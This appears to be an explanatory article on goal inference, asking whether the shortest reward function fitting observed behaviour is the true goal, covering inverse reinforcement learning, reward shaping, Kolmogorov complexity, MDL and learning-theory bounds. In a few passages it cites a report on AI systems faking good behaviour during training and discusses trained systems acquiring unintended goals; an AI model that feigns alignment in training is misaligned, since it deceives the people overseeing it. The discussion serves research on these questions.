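# Is the simplest description of a learned goal likely to be the true goal?

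## Learned goals, true goals and goals that fit the same behaviour

Goal inference means working out what an agent is trying to achieve from a record of what it does. Economists do this with consumers, biologists with animals, and computer scientists with human drivers whose skills they want a machine to learn. The same problem now arises with AI systems, because engineers train systems whose goals nobody wrote down. Even a long record usually fits many different goals. A common way to choose among them is to take the one with the shortest description, following Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation that fits the facts is preferable. But it is hard to establish whether the shortest fitting goal is likely to be the true one.

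Suppose a person visits an orchard every week and always picks red apples. So far, every red apple there has been sweet and every green one has been sour. The person may want sweet apples or may want red ones (perhaps for a painting), and we can't tell which from these visits.

### Rewards, policies and discounting

The standard vocabulary comes from the Markov decision process, a model of an agent that makes a series of choices. At each moment the world is in some state s, which in the orchard includes which apples hang on which tree and what is already in the basket. The agent takes an action a, and the world moves to a next state s′ with probabilities called the dynamics. A reward function R represents a goal by assigning a number to each state, or to each action in a state. One reward function for the orchard gives 1 for picking a red apple, another gives 1 for picking a sweet apple,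 and both give 0 for anything else. A policy is a rule that determines what the agent does in each state. "Pick the red ones" is the best policy in this orchard for both reward functions.

Later rewards usually count for less than immediate ones. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much less. The agent's total is the first reward, plus γ times the second, plus γ² times the third, and so on. With γ = 0.9, an apple worth 10 now is worth 9 if it takes one extra step to reach and 8.1 if it takes two. A policy is optimal if it makes the expected total as large as possible.

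Reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and searches for a good policy by trial and error. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from observed behaviour. Ng and Russell introduced this problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) and identified its main obstacle, which they called degeneracy. The same observed policy is optimal under a large set of reward functions.

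This doesn't matter to someone who only wants to copy the behaviour, but it becomes a problem when circumstances change. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of IRL and its counterpart in economics, describe a case from Denmark. The Danish tax on new cars had long been among the highest in the world and had hardly varied, so past behaviour gave no direct evidence of what Danes would do under a lower one. Economists therefore estimated car buyers' preferences from their choices under the high tax, then computed what people with those preferences would do under other rates. They concluded that a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher one on petrol would leave most citizens better off, raise more revenue and cut carbon dioxide emissions. Such a forecast relies on the inferred preferences under conditions where there is no behaviour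 to check them against.

In the orchard example, the red apples turn out sour and the green ones sweet after a dry summer. A person who wants sweet apples will switch to green once they find out, but a person who wants red apples will not. A household robot that inferred the wrong reward function from watching the person the year before will now bring home the wrong apples, even though that reward function fitted everything the robot had observed.

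### Two readings of "learned goal"

The phrase "learned goal" covers two situations. In one, an observer learns a person's goal, as the household robot does. The learned goal is then an estimate, and it is true if it matches what the person wants or would endorse. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that not every use of IRL needs such a match. A program built only to imitate a person can do well with a reward function that gets the person's motives wrong, but a program built to understand what the person is after needs one that gets them right.

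In the other situation a machine acquires a goal of its own. Engineers train a neural network, a program with a great many adjustable numbers, by nudging those numbers towards settings that score well. Say they build a picking robot, train it in this same orchard, and score it on the sweetness of its apples. The finished network may steer by sweetness or by redness, since either would have earned full marks. Here the true goal is whatever actually drives the robot's choices. That could be redness, even though the engineers wanted sweetness, and an observer who concluded "it is after red apples" would then be right about the goal while the engineers still had a faulty robot. (The network might also have no tidy goal at all, only a bundle of habits, in which case it is less clear what a true answer would be.)

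In both cases, someone has behaviour from a limited range of situations and must choose among several reward functions that all fit it. Researchers call the goal unidentifiable when no amount of the available data can narrow the set to one. Unidentifiability has several causes, some much more harmful than others.

### Constants and units

The crudest example of a goal that fits the same behaviour is a reward function that gives every outcome the same value. An agent with this reward does equally well whether it picks red apples or any others, so every policy is optimal for it, including the observed one. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that no experiment on an optimal agent can rule out the all-zero reward. This reward also has about the shortest description a reward function can have, which is a problem for choosing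 goals by brevity alone. In practice, researchers exclude it by hand or assume that the agent picks better actions more often than worse ones and picks at random when it has no preference. Under that assumption, a long run of only red apples is evidence against indifference.

The next cause of ambiguity is the choice of units. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to each, doesn't change the agent's choices. In Amin and Singh's example of a world with four states, the rewards (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) express the same preferences, because subtracting 1 from each reward in the first set and dividing by 3 gives the second. Asking which is the agent's real reward function is like asking whether a price is really in dollars or in cents. Amin and Singh call the ambiguity that comes from constant rewards and from units representational unidentifiability,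 and the units can be chosen by convention without losing anything.

### Potential shaping

A less obvious family of look-alikes comes from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. Give each state s any number Φ(s), its potential, and define a new reward function:

R′(s,a,s′) = R(s,a,s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

R and R′ have the same optimal policies because the extra terms along a path sum to −Φ of the starting state, which is the same for every path from there. The other terms cancel, since the discounted γΦ(s′) from each step offsets the −Φ(s) from the next.

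An example with three states can be used to check this: the orchard gate, the tree and home. The person starts at the gate. They can take a green apple from a box there and go home, which is worth 6 to them. Or they can walk to the tree, which is worth 0, and then pick a red apple and go home, which is worth 10. The discount factor γ is 0.9, and the potential is 10 at the tree and 0 at the gate and at home.

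| Step | R | γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) | R′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate to tree | 0 | 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9 | 9 |
| Tree to home, with a red apple | 10 | 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −10 | 0 |
| Gate to home, with a green apple | 6 | 0 | 6 |

The long route is worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 under R and 9 + 0.9 × 0 = 9 under R′. The short route is worth 6 under both, so the person walks to the tree either way. If the gate had a potential of 2, both routes would lose 2 and their order would stay the same.

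The same behaviour is best under R and R′, although they divide the reward differently between the walk and picking the apple. R′ rewards the walk and gives nothing for picking the apple, but the person still picks it because shaping also changes the reward for steps nobody takes. Leaving the tree empty-handed was worth 0 under R and is worth −10 under R′.

Extra rewards that do not come from a potential offer no such guarantee. Klassen (2016), in slides on *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, uses the example of a simulated bicycle that loses 1 point per step and gains 100 at its destination, with no discounting. If each step in the right direction also earns a bonus of 3, a step forward earns 2 in total and a step back loses 1. The rider can then gain a point on every round trip for ever, which earns more than arriving. This happened in an experiment in the 1990s, where the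 simulated bicycle went round in circles of 20 to 50 metres near its starting point. Subtracting 3 points for each step away from the goal fixes the problem, because it turns the bonus into a difference of potentials. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse, that apart from positive rescaling, this kind of shaping is the only change that is safe without further knowledge of the environment.

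The guarantee holds only if the γ in the formula is the agent's own discount factor. Suppose the person at the gate becomes less patient and γ drops to 0.5. Under R the long route is now worth 5, so they take the green apple, but under R′ it is still worth 9, so they walk to the tree. The two reward functions now lead to different choices, although no observation could distinguish them at the old discount factor. Skalse and Abate prove that, in any environment where actions make a difference, every true reward function has a shaped version that fits the same behaviour but leads to very poor choices under a different discount factor, however close the two factors are. The closer they are, the larger the potential has to be, but the behaviour places no limit on its size.

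### Too few environments

Redness and sweetness are different properties, but they always occurred together in the orchard. Amin and Singh call this kind of ambiguity experimental unidentifiability, and their remedy is to change the environment and observe the agent again. In their example, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to a square x. It may be that only x is rewarding, or that another square, y, is slightly less rewarding and lies on some of the shortest paths. The experimenter then moves the walls. In one new maze, the agent's behaviour shows that it does value y. In another, where x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4, the agent settles for y because x is too far, which begins to show how much it values one relative to the other.

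If the experimenter can redesign the environment without restriction, this procedure finds the whole reward function. Amin and Singh first have the agent choose between staying in one state and switching to another. Each experiment halves the list of candidates for the best state, and the same method finds the worst. Then, for every other state, they offer the agent a choice between staying there for certain and a gamble between the worst state and the best. The odds at which the agent is indifferent show where that state's reward lies between those of the worst and best states, and repeated halving finds those odds to any desired accuracy. For d states and a tolerance of ε, the number of experiments grows only as log(d/ε).

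In the orchard, one choice between a sour red apple and a sweet green one would be enough, provided the person has tasted both. But the theorem assumes an agent that always acts optimally, a reward that depends only on the state, and an experimenter who can set the dynamics at will, which Amin and Singh consider unrealistic. In their simulations, the experimenter could only move walls in a 10 × 10 maze. One square was worth 10, five were worth 1, and the rest were worth nothing. With a single maze and a standard selection rule that already favours rewards with few non-zero entries, even the best of many attempts was off by more than 5 on at least one square.

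Later work has reduced the number of environments needed. According to *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), even unlimited data from one fixed environment determines the reward only up to potential shaping and any changes in situations that the optimal policy never meets. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, build on results showing that two environments can be enough if their dynamics differ sufficiently. This works because their reward depends only on the state and the action, so a shaping term has to average the potential over the possible next states. An average that cancels under one set of dynamics generally does not cancel under another. Their method chooses which environment to request next, and it learned equally transferable rewards from as little as a fifth of the demonstrations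 rival methods needed. It requires a known model of how the expert turns rewards into choices, and it can only learn what the available environments can reveal.

How well behaviour identifies a reward function depends partly on the form that function may take. Skalse and Abate allow the reward to depend on where a step lands, and describe a grid with a slippery floor. An agent that steps right is equally likely to land on the square to its right, the one above that square or the one below it. One reward function gives 1 for each of the three landings, and another gives −1 for the square straight ahead and 2 for each diagonal, with the signs reversed for steps to the left. Both average 1 for a step to the right, so they produce identical behaviour on the slippery floor. On a dry floor, where every step goes straight, the first sends the agent right and the second sends it left. Their theorem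 covers any change in the dynamics, however slight. An observer can remove this particular ambiguity by deciding beforehand to consider only rewards that depend on the state and the action, but the data provide no basis for that decision.

All of this assumes that the agent pursues its goal competently, or at least makes mistakes of a known kind. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, give irrationality as another reason why an agent's behaviour may not identify its reward function. Observing the agent in more environments may not remove this problem, because the observer must also guess the planner, the process that turns a reward function into a policy.

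### When the choice matters

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) provides a test for these cases. Ambiguity is harmless if every reward function that fits the data leads to the same result in the intended use. Rescaled rewards pass for any use that depends only on what the agent will choose. Shaped rewards pass as long as the discount factor stays the same. Redness and sweetness pass in the old orchard but fail once there is a sour red apple. Calling two goals "behaviourally equivalent" therefore means little without specifying the range of situations, since goals that are equivalent in every situation observed so far can be opposed in every later one.

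Skalse and colleagues observe that when the new situations hardly overlap with the old ones, the inferred reward mostly reflects the learning algorithm's inductive bias, its built-in preference for some answers over others. According to *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025), most current methods pick an arbitrary reward from the feasible set, the set of rewards that fit the behaviour, and treat it as the true one. Others average over the set with weights fixed in advance, and *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) finds that the most popular choice of weights is biased.

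Simplicity at least gives a reason to choose one goal over another. The goals that fit the behaviour in the orchard include redness and sweetness, but also red apples until the end of next year and green ones after that, and red apples except on days when a comet is visible. Hardly anyone takes the last two seriously, apparently because of their extra clauses. It is much less clear that we can choose between redness and sweetness in the same way.

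Many reward functions can fit a record of an agent's behaviour over a stated range of situations. The claim is that the shortest of them, when written in a language chosen before looking at the record, is likely to be behaviourally equivalent to the agent's true goal over the wider range of situations in which someone means to rely on it. For the claim to hold, the shortest function need not have the right units or potential, except where a change of discount would expose them, but it must give the right answer about sour red apples. A person's true goal is what they want or would endorse, and an observer's preference for short descriptions has no influence on that. A trained network's true goal is what drives its choices, and here the claim could also be true because the training process may itself favour simple goals.

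## How the simplicity of a goal is measured

Comparing two goals by length requires writing both in the same language. The most general method treats a reward function as a computer program that takes a description of the situation and returns a number. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x and then stops. The object can be a string of digits, a picture or the text of another program, such as a reward function.

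*Two-Dimensional Kolmogorov Complexity and Validation of the Coding Theorem Method by Compressibility* (2012) illustrates Kolmogorov complexity with a string that alternates 0 and 1. A program can print the string by repeating "01" a stated number of times, and doubling its length adds only about one bit to that number. A string of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no program much shorter than itself, because the program has to contain the string.

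No algorithm can compute K(x) for every x. Running all programs in order of length until one prints x can fail, because some programs never stop and no general method can tell which. In practice, people use a stand-in, such as the size of x after file compression.

### Length and fit

Real records contain slips and odd choices, so a measure of simplicity has to be weighed against fit. The minimum description length (MDL) rule does this by adding two lengths together. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, give the standard two-part form, in which the best hypothesis H for the data x is the one that minimises

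L(H) − log₂ P(x | H)

L(H) is the number of bits needed to write down the hypothesis H. P(x | H) is the probability that H assigns to the data x, and −log₂ P(x | H) is the number of bits needed to write down the data for someone who already has H. An outcome with probability 1/8 takes 3 bits, and an outcome that H makes certain takes none.

Suppose the person in the orchard has picked 200 apples, always with both colours in reach, and four of them were green. One hypothesis is that the person wants red apples and slips 2% of the time. Encoding the picks then takes about 0.14 bits per apple, or 28 bits in all. Another hypothesis adds that the person wants green apples whenever a comet is visible, which happens to cover all four exceptions. The picks then need no bits, but if the extra clause takes 40 bits to write, the first hypothesis still gives a total description 12 bits shorter. If eight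 apples had been green, all picked on comet days, encoding the picks without the clause would take about 48 bits, so adding it would shorten the total.

When two goals fit every observation equally well, as redness and sweetness did in the old orchard, the second term is the same for both and L(H) alone decides. (To give a probability for the data at all, H must include a planner as well as a goal, which causes trouble when people are not fully rational.)

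### Goals described with the help of other knowledge

The conditional complexity K(x | y) is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x when given y. If y is a world model, meaning everything the describer already knows about how things work, then K(x | y) counts only the information missing from y. For example, explaining sweetness from scratch would take a long text about fruit, sugar and tongues, but most people already know about these things, so they need a shorter explanation.

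Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, a report on whether AI systems might fake good behaviour during training, argues that the simplicity of a capable system's goal should be measured by what the goal adds to the concepts the system already has. Such a system needs the concept of honesty, for instance, whether or not it wants to be honest. The goal only adds a pointer to the concept, an instruction along the lines of "go for that". Carlsmith compares pleasure with wabi-sabi, the Japanese appreciation of imperfect and impermanent beauty. In the example, a mind stores its concepts in a numbered list, starting with those that need the least storage. Pleasure takes 23 parameters to store and is number 15 on the list, while wabi-sabi takes 10,000 and is number 125,355. Writing the first number takes 4 bits and writing the second takes 17, so the goals differ by only 13 bits, although the concepts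 differ by thousands of parameters. Carlsmith offers this as a toy picture and doubts that we should rely on it, since nobody knows whether networks store or look up concepts in this way.

### Parameters and running time

Another measure of simplicity counts a neural network's parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what it has learned. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, count b bits for each parameter and add the length of the code that specifies the network's layout. Carlsmith contrasts "parameter simplicity" with "re-writing simplicity", the length of the network's algorithm when rewritten in a language such as Python. He prefers parameter simplicity because it needs no outside language and because training has only a limited number of parameters available, but he leaves open how to count the parameters that serve one goal. The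 total is a poor guide to what a network has learned, because storing every parameter can greatly overstate the information in a large network trained on little data, as Finzi and colleagues point out. They encode the training process instead.

None of these measures charges for time. The shortest program for x may be very slow, while a longer one such as "print x" is fast, as *Algorithmic statistics* (2016) notes. Leonid Levin's measure Kt adds a charge for running time. According to the definition in *Theory and Applications of Probabilistic Kolmogorov Complexity* (2022), Kt(x) is the smallest value of

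|p| + ⌈log₂ t⌉

over all programs p that print x within t steps, where |p| is the length of p and the brackets round up. Each doubling of the running time costs one bit. A 100-bit program that needs 2⁶⁰ steps scores 160, and a 150-bit program that needs 2⁸ steps scores 158, so Kolmogorov complexity favours the first and Kt the second. A goal such as "pick the apples that will make the family happiest over the next fifty years" is short to state, but checking it would mean simulating fifty years, and Kt charges for that.

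### Red and sweet in two languages

All of these lengths depend on the language used. Suppose two engineers write reward functions for the picking robot, and both programs receive the same full record of the orchard, down to the molecules. The first engineer's language has built-in commands for the colour and brightness of each pixel in a camera image, while the second's has commands for the amount of each substance in an object. The lengths below are invented but consistent with each other.

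| Goal | Length in the language of pixels | Length in the language of chemistry |
|---|---|---|
| Pick red apples | 40 bits | 300 bits |
| Pick sweet apples | 500 bits | 50 bits |

In the language of pixels, "red" takes 40 bits because it is a quick comparison of colour values. "Sweet" takes 500 bits, of which 450 define the chemical commands that the language lacks and 50 are the chemical program itself. In the language of chemistry, "sweet" takes only those 50 bits because it is defined by sugar and acid. "Red" takes 300 bits, of which 260 describe how pigments reflect light and how a camera records it, and 40 are the pixel program. Both engineers choose the shortest goal that fits, so the one using pixels concludes that the person wants red apples and the one using chemistry concludes that the person wants sweet ones. If each extra bit halves a goal's prior probability, the first engineer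 starts with odds of 2⁴⁶⁰ to 1 for redness and the second with odds of 2²⁵⁰ to 1 for sweetness.

The usual answer to this worry is the invariance theorem. For any two universal languages, meaning languages that can express every possible program, there is a constant C such that for every x

|K₁(x) − K₂(x)| ≤ C

The constant depends on the two languages but not on x. The proof uses the engineers' method of beginning a program in one language with an interpreter for the other. *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity* (2024) gives the example of a Python interpreter written in C++, whose length is the constant for those two languages. For the engineers, C is 450 bits. A ranking of two goals is certain to hold in both languages if the gap between their lengths exceeds the combined length of the two interpreters, here 450 + 260 = 710 bits. Neither gap in the table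 exceeds that. In general, C can be arbitrarily large, and it matters most for objects with short descriptions.

People often say that the constant matters less as data accumulate, and *Solomonoff induction* (2026) explains in what sense this is true. If we fix two languages and then lengthen the sequence, its complexity per symbol becomes the same in both. But if we fix the sequence first and then choose the languages, the difference between its two complexities "can be literally anything". Choosing a goal is closer to the second case. When two goals fit the record equally well, encoding the record takes the same number of bits under each, so those bits cancel when we compare the goals. Another ten years of sweet red apples would therefore leave the engineers' disagreement unchanged.

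Only data on which the goals disagree can help. Suppose the dry summer has produced sour red apples and sweet green ones, and that the person picks the apple they don't want 1% of the time. Choosing a sweet green apple over a sour red one then has a probability of 0.99 if they want sweetness and 0.01 if they want redness, so each such choice provides about 6.6 bits of evidence for sweetness. It would take 70 of these choices to overcome the first engineer's starting preference. Yang and colleagues describe a similar limit in learning theory, where moving to a more general language can leave the guarantee for familiar situations almost unchanged, but the MDL rule may still select a different hypothesis.

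The problem is worse when an agent acts on the goal it has inferred, because its beliefs then affect what it gets to see. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) studies AIXI, a theoretical agent that weights every computable environment by its simplicity and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No invariance theorem is known for AIXI, and the paper describes unlucky choices of language that make it misbehave drastically. A household robot that starts out convinced that redness is the goal could be in a similar position if it keeps bringing red apples and never offers a green one.

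### Grue and the search for a natural language

The philosopher Nelson Goodman had made a related point about ordinary words, that how complicated a definition is depends on which words we start with. Goodman called an object "grue" if someone observes it before a certain date and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Every green emerald observed before that date is also grue, but "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" give different predictions for later ones. Rejecting grue because its definition is more complicated assumes that we start with "green" and "blue". Goodman also defined "bleen", with the colours swapped, and someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define green as "grue if first observed before the date, and bleen otherwise".

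The same goes for the person who supposedly wants red apples until the end of next year and green ones after that. Suppose a language has the word "reen" for things that are red until the end of next year and green after that, and "gred" for the reverse. In that language, "wants reen apples" is the short goal, and "wants red apples" becomes "wants reen apples until the end of next year and gred ones after that". Goodman's own solution was to prefer words that have featured in successful predictions before. This favours "red" over "reen" because of its track record, not its brevity.

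A more direct response is to exclude contrived languages. Müller (2010) tried to find a principled way to do this in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*. Müller starts with an ordinary universal computer, U_nice, and a string of a million coin tosses, which almost certainly has no short program on U_nice. A second computer, U_bad, prints this string when its input is 0. When the input starts with 1, U_bad ignores the 1 and behaves like U_nice. U_bad can therefore run any U_nice program with one extra bit, so it is also universal, but the string's complexity on U_bad is one bit instead of about a million.

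U_bad needs one bit to imitate U_nice, while U_nice needs the whole million-bit string to imitate U_bad. Müller therefore considered a random walk in which each computer receives random bits and turns into whichever computer those bits make it imitate. If contrived computers are hard to imitate, the walk should spend most of its time at natural ones. The share of time spent at each computer could then serve as its weight in an average, which would not depend on any single computer.

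Müller proved that for the set of all universal computers no such shares exist. The walk can follow a chain of computers, each of which imitates the next with a probability that rapidly approaches 1, and never come back. The method works for some smaller sets of computers, but systematically renaming the outputs of every computer in such a set produces another set that works just as well, so someone still has to choose between them. Müller argues that every similar attempt will have this problem. To state the complexity of a box of gas, for instance, we must first encode the gas as a string, and nothing in the gas determines whether positions or velocities come first.

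Other proposals have similar problems. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a thesis on idealised learning agents, considers admitting only languages with a short interpreter in some reference language, but notes that this only moves the choice to the reference language. Bauwens, Kozachinskiy and Shen (2025), in *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?*, examine the extra requirements suggested since 1965. Requiring a stronger form of universality, for example, leaves the set of possible complexity functions unchanged in many cases.

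### Simple or merely probable

Carlsmith distinguishes a substantive sense of "simple" from a trivial one. In the substantive sense, simplicity has its own measure, such as program length in Python, and Occam's razor says that hypotheses that are simpler by this measure are more likely to be true, a claim that could be false. In the trivial sense, calling a hypothesis simple just means that it was already probable before the evidence came in. Suppose a thousand people in a town are equally likely to be a murderer, and half of them are men. It takes one bit of evidence to establish that the murderer is a man, and several more to establish that he also has brown hair and a dog. We can call the first hypothesis simpler, but then simpler hypotheses are more likely by definition. Some claims about simple goals don't depend on the choice of language, but only because they use "simple" in this trivial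 sense.

The MDL formula does not prevent this. For any prior probabilities P(H) that someone assigns to hypotheses, there is a code that describes each one in about log₂ 1/P(H) bits. With that code, the MDL rule selects the hypothesis with the largest P(H) × P(x | H), which is the most probable one given the data x. An observer who favours sweetness because people generally eat their apples can give "sweet" a short code and then conclude that sweetness is the simplest goal. This may well be the right answer, but the support for it comes from the observer's knowledge about people rather than from the length of the description.

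Carlsmith calls it "simplicity realism" to think that simplicity is an objective property, independent of any language, which the various measures all track imperfectly. Carlsmith suspects that many discussions in computer science tacitly rely on this view. Carlsmith does not assume it, but allows that it may have some merit because different measures often give similar results.

### Do the measures agree?

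There is some evidence that different measures of simplicity agree. *A Review of Methods for Estimating Algorithmic Complexity* (2020) compares the outputs of three different kinds of simple computer: Turing machines, cellular automata and tag systems. Strings that are common in the output of one kind tend to be common in the others, and the three rank short strings in a similar order. *Algorithmic complexity for psychology* (2014) points out that the invariance theorem gives no reason to expect this for short strings. It also reports that, for strings of a few hundred to about a thousand bits, complexity estimates based on small Turing machines correlate strongly with those from file-compression programs. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) connects program length with neural networks by showing that training a network to keep its parameters small already strongly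 favours algorithmically simple solutions.

This makes it unlikely that simplicity is entirely subjective. But researchers designed the machines in these comparisons to be compact, and U_bad was not among them. *On the Foundations of Universal Sequence Prediction* defends Kolmogorov complexity by arguing that reasonable universal machines have interpreters of reasonable size, which leaves open what makes a machine reasonable. The comparisons also start with strings of bits, whereas a goal is about things in the world, such as apples, which someone must first encode as bits.

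*Cognitive Thermometers* (2026) discusses a case where this matters, the complexity of words such as "all", "most" and "at least three". Such words share certain features across human languages. An earlier study used a file-compression method to measure whether words with these features are simpler, as one might expect. One feature did go with lower complexity, but others often went with higher complexity. Even a measure that is nearly independent of language requires a choice about how the mind encodes objects, and that choice strongly affects the measure's predictions.

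A better reply is to measure simplicity in the language the learner already has. People have a concept of red but not of reen, and which concepts a learner has is a matter of fact. But when a robot observes a person, each has its own set of concepts. A robot that knows the world through a camera may find redness simplest, while the person, who has tasted the apples, may find sweetness simplest. The robot could try to use the person's concepts, but it would have to learn them first.

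The reply works better for a trained network, since any goal it has must be encoded in its own parameters. The relevant measure is therefore how simple the goal is for the network, and our own sense of what is simple may mislead us. Carlsmith remarks that people find "threat" a simple concept but not "hydrogen", plausibly because threats mattered more in our evolution.

Suppose the robot and the person share the same 131,072 concepts, and a pointer to any one of them takes 17 bits. "Red" and "sweet" are then equally simple. "Red until the end of next year and green after that" takes 68 bits, because it needs pointers to red, green, the date and the idea of a switch. With this vocabulary, comparing simplicity is a good way to dismiss contrived goals, but it doesn't distinguish between two ordinary ones. Shorter pointers for more familiar concepts would break the tie, though perhaps only by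 a few bits, and Carlsmith expects such differences to be very small in large networks.

### Observers with limited computing power

Learners also differ in how much they can compute, and recent work makes this part of the measure. Finzi and colleagues set a time limit T and consider programs P that can assign a probability to the data X within that limit. They then choose the program that minimises

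|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

where E is the average over the data that the source might produce. This is the MDL formula with a deadline. The length of the winning program is the "epiplexity" of the data, the amount of structure that an observer with this time limit can extract. The second term, the time-bounded entropy, is what remains unpredictable to that observer.

Pseudorandom numbers show that a measure can penalize running time, as Levin's does, and still miss how hard a description is to find. A pseudorandom generator expands a secret seed of k bits into a much longer string of n bits. Anyone with the seed can produce the string quickly, so both its Kolmogorov complexity and its Kt are low, not much more than k. Without the seed, no feasible computation can distinguish the string from coin tosses. Finzi and colleagues prove that for an observer limited to feasible computations, such strings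 have almost n bits of entropy and almost no structure, because the observer can't find the short description. Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026), in *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity*, conclude that classical Kolmogorov complexity is not by itself an adequate foundation for computational learning, which also needs a theory of how hard short descriptions are to find. In goal inference, "the shortest goal that fits" therefore usually means the shortest one anyone has found.

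A time limit can also change what the best description contains. In Conway's Game of Life, a few rules determine which cells of a grid switch on and off. An observer with unlimited computing power can run the rules. Finzi and colleagues note that a limited observer does better to learn about the objects that emerge, such as small patterns called gliders that travel across the grid, although these objects are not part of the rules. Similarly, a simulation of every atom could predict which apples the person in the orchard will pick without reference to what they want. An observer who can't run that simulation needs concepts such as "wants sweet apples", and which of these concepts are worth the length they add to the description may depend on how much the observer can compute.

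Epiplexity still depends on a language, because its definition fixes a universal machine. In practice, Finzi and colleagues search only among neural networks, so the network's design plays the role of the language. They present epiplexity mainly as a way to choose training data. It measures how much structure a learner extracts, whether or not that structure is relevant to a particular task.

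## What learning theory proves about simple hypotheses

Learning theory is the mathematical study of how well a rule learned from examples works on new ones. It provides the strongest case for Occam's razor, because some of its theorems show that a short rule that fits enough data will probably predict well, even if the world is complicated. But those theorems are about predicting what an agent does, and inferring its goal also requires finding out what it wants.

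### The Occam bound

Suppose an observer in the orchard tries to predict which of two apples the person will pick. A hypothesis h is a rule that makes this prediction, such as "the redder one". Its training error is the share of recorded choices it gets wrong, and its true error is the probability that it gets a new choice wrong. The theory assumes that old and new choices are independent draws from the same probability distribution.

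For a single rule chosen in advance, the training error is a good estimate of the true error. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, the probability that the two differ by more than ε after m choices is at most 2e^(−2mε²). With 10,000 choices, the probability of a gap of more than two percentage points is below 0.1%.

An observer who searches through many rules and keeps one that fits may end up with a bad rule that fit by luck. A rule no better than a coin toss gets 20 choices in a row right about once in a million tries. There are at most 1,024 rules of ten bits, so the chance that any useless one among them fits all 20 choices is below one in a thousand. There are about a million rules of 20 bits, so even if they were all useless, we should expect about one of them to fit. A perfect fit is therefore much stronger evidence for a ten-bit rule than for a 20-bit one.

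Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in *Understanding Machine Learning*, turn this counting argument into a bound for rules of every length at once. They write the rules in a prefix-free code, in which no description is the beginning of another. By the Kraft inequality, the sum of 2^(−|h|) over all rules is then at most 1, where |h| is the length in bits of the description of rule h. If you toss a fair coin and write 0 for heads and 1 for tails until the string matches some rule's description, a given description of |h| bits comes up with probability 2^(−|h|). The probabilities of different outcomes can't add up to more than 1, so the sum can't either.

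The observer now picks δ, the total risk of being misled that they will accept, and gives each rule a share of it equal to δ × 2^(−|h|). Hoeffding's inequality converts each share into a limit on the gap between that rule's training error and its true error. Long rules get tiny shares and therefore loose limits. The probability that at least one rule exceeds its limit is no more than the sum of all the shares (this step is called a union bound), and the Kraft inequality keeps that sum at or below δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, every rule satisfies

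true error ≤ training error + √( (|h| + ln(2/δ)) / 2m )

With m = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the added term is about 0.072 for a rule of 100 bits and 0.224 for a rule of 1,000 bits. If both rules get 2% of the record wrong, the upper bound on their error rate for new choices is 9.2% for the short rule and 24.4% for the long one. The long rule would need a record of nearly 97,000 choices to have the same added term as the short one has with 10,000.

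Yang and colleagues use the same method to derive a tighter bound for a rule that makes no mistakes on the recorded choices. A rule with true error p fits all m choices with probability (1 − p)^m, which shrinks exponentially as m grows. The resulting limit on the true error is (|h| ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / m. With the same m and δ as before, the limit is 0.7% for a 100-bit rule and 7.0% for a 1,000-bit rule.

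The derivation requires the observer to fix the code before seeing the data, but it doesn't assume that the best rule is short. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David point out that a different code could give 3 bits to the rule that looked complicated and 100,000 bits to its rival, and the bound would still hold. They conclude that there is "no inherent generalizability difference between hypotheses". When a rule that was given a short description in advance fits the data, that is better evidence than a pattern someone noticed afterwards.

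### Solomonoff prediction

The Occam bound depends on independent draws from an unchanging source. Ray Solomonoff, who developed a general theory of prediction in the 1960s, found a guarantee that doesn't require either condition. His method gives every program that could be producing the observations a weight of 2^(−length). It drops a program as soon as an observation contradicts it and predicts by a weighted vote among the rest. No algorithm can do this exactly, for the same reason that none can compute Kolmogorov complexity, but the ideal method shows what a preference for short programs could achieve.

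Suppose the true source is a deterministic program of k bits. It starts with weight 2^(−k) and keeps it, because no observation contradicts it. The weights of all the programs add up to at most 1 at the start. Whenever the vote gives a probability of one half or less to what happens next, at least half of the remaining weight disappears. This can happen at most k times, because one more halving would bring the total below the weight of the true program alone. So if a 50-bit program governs the orchard, the vote can be this wrong at most 50 times, however many observations there are.

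Solomonoff proved a similar result for sources that involve chance. The error at each step is the squared difference between the predicted and the true probability that the next bit is 1. The expected sum of these errors over an infinite sequence is at most (ln 2)/2 × K, or about 0.35K, where K is the length of the shortest program that computes the true probabilities.

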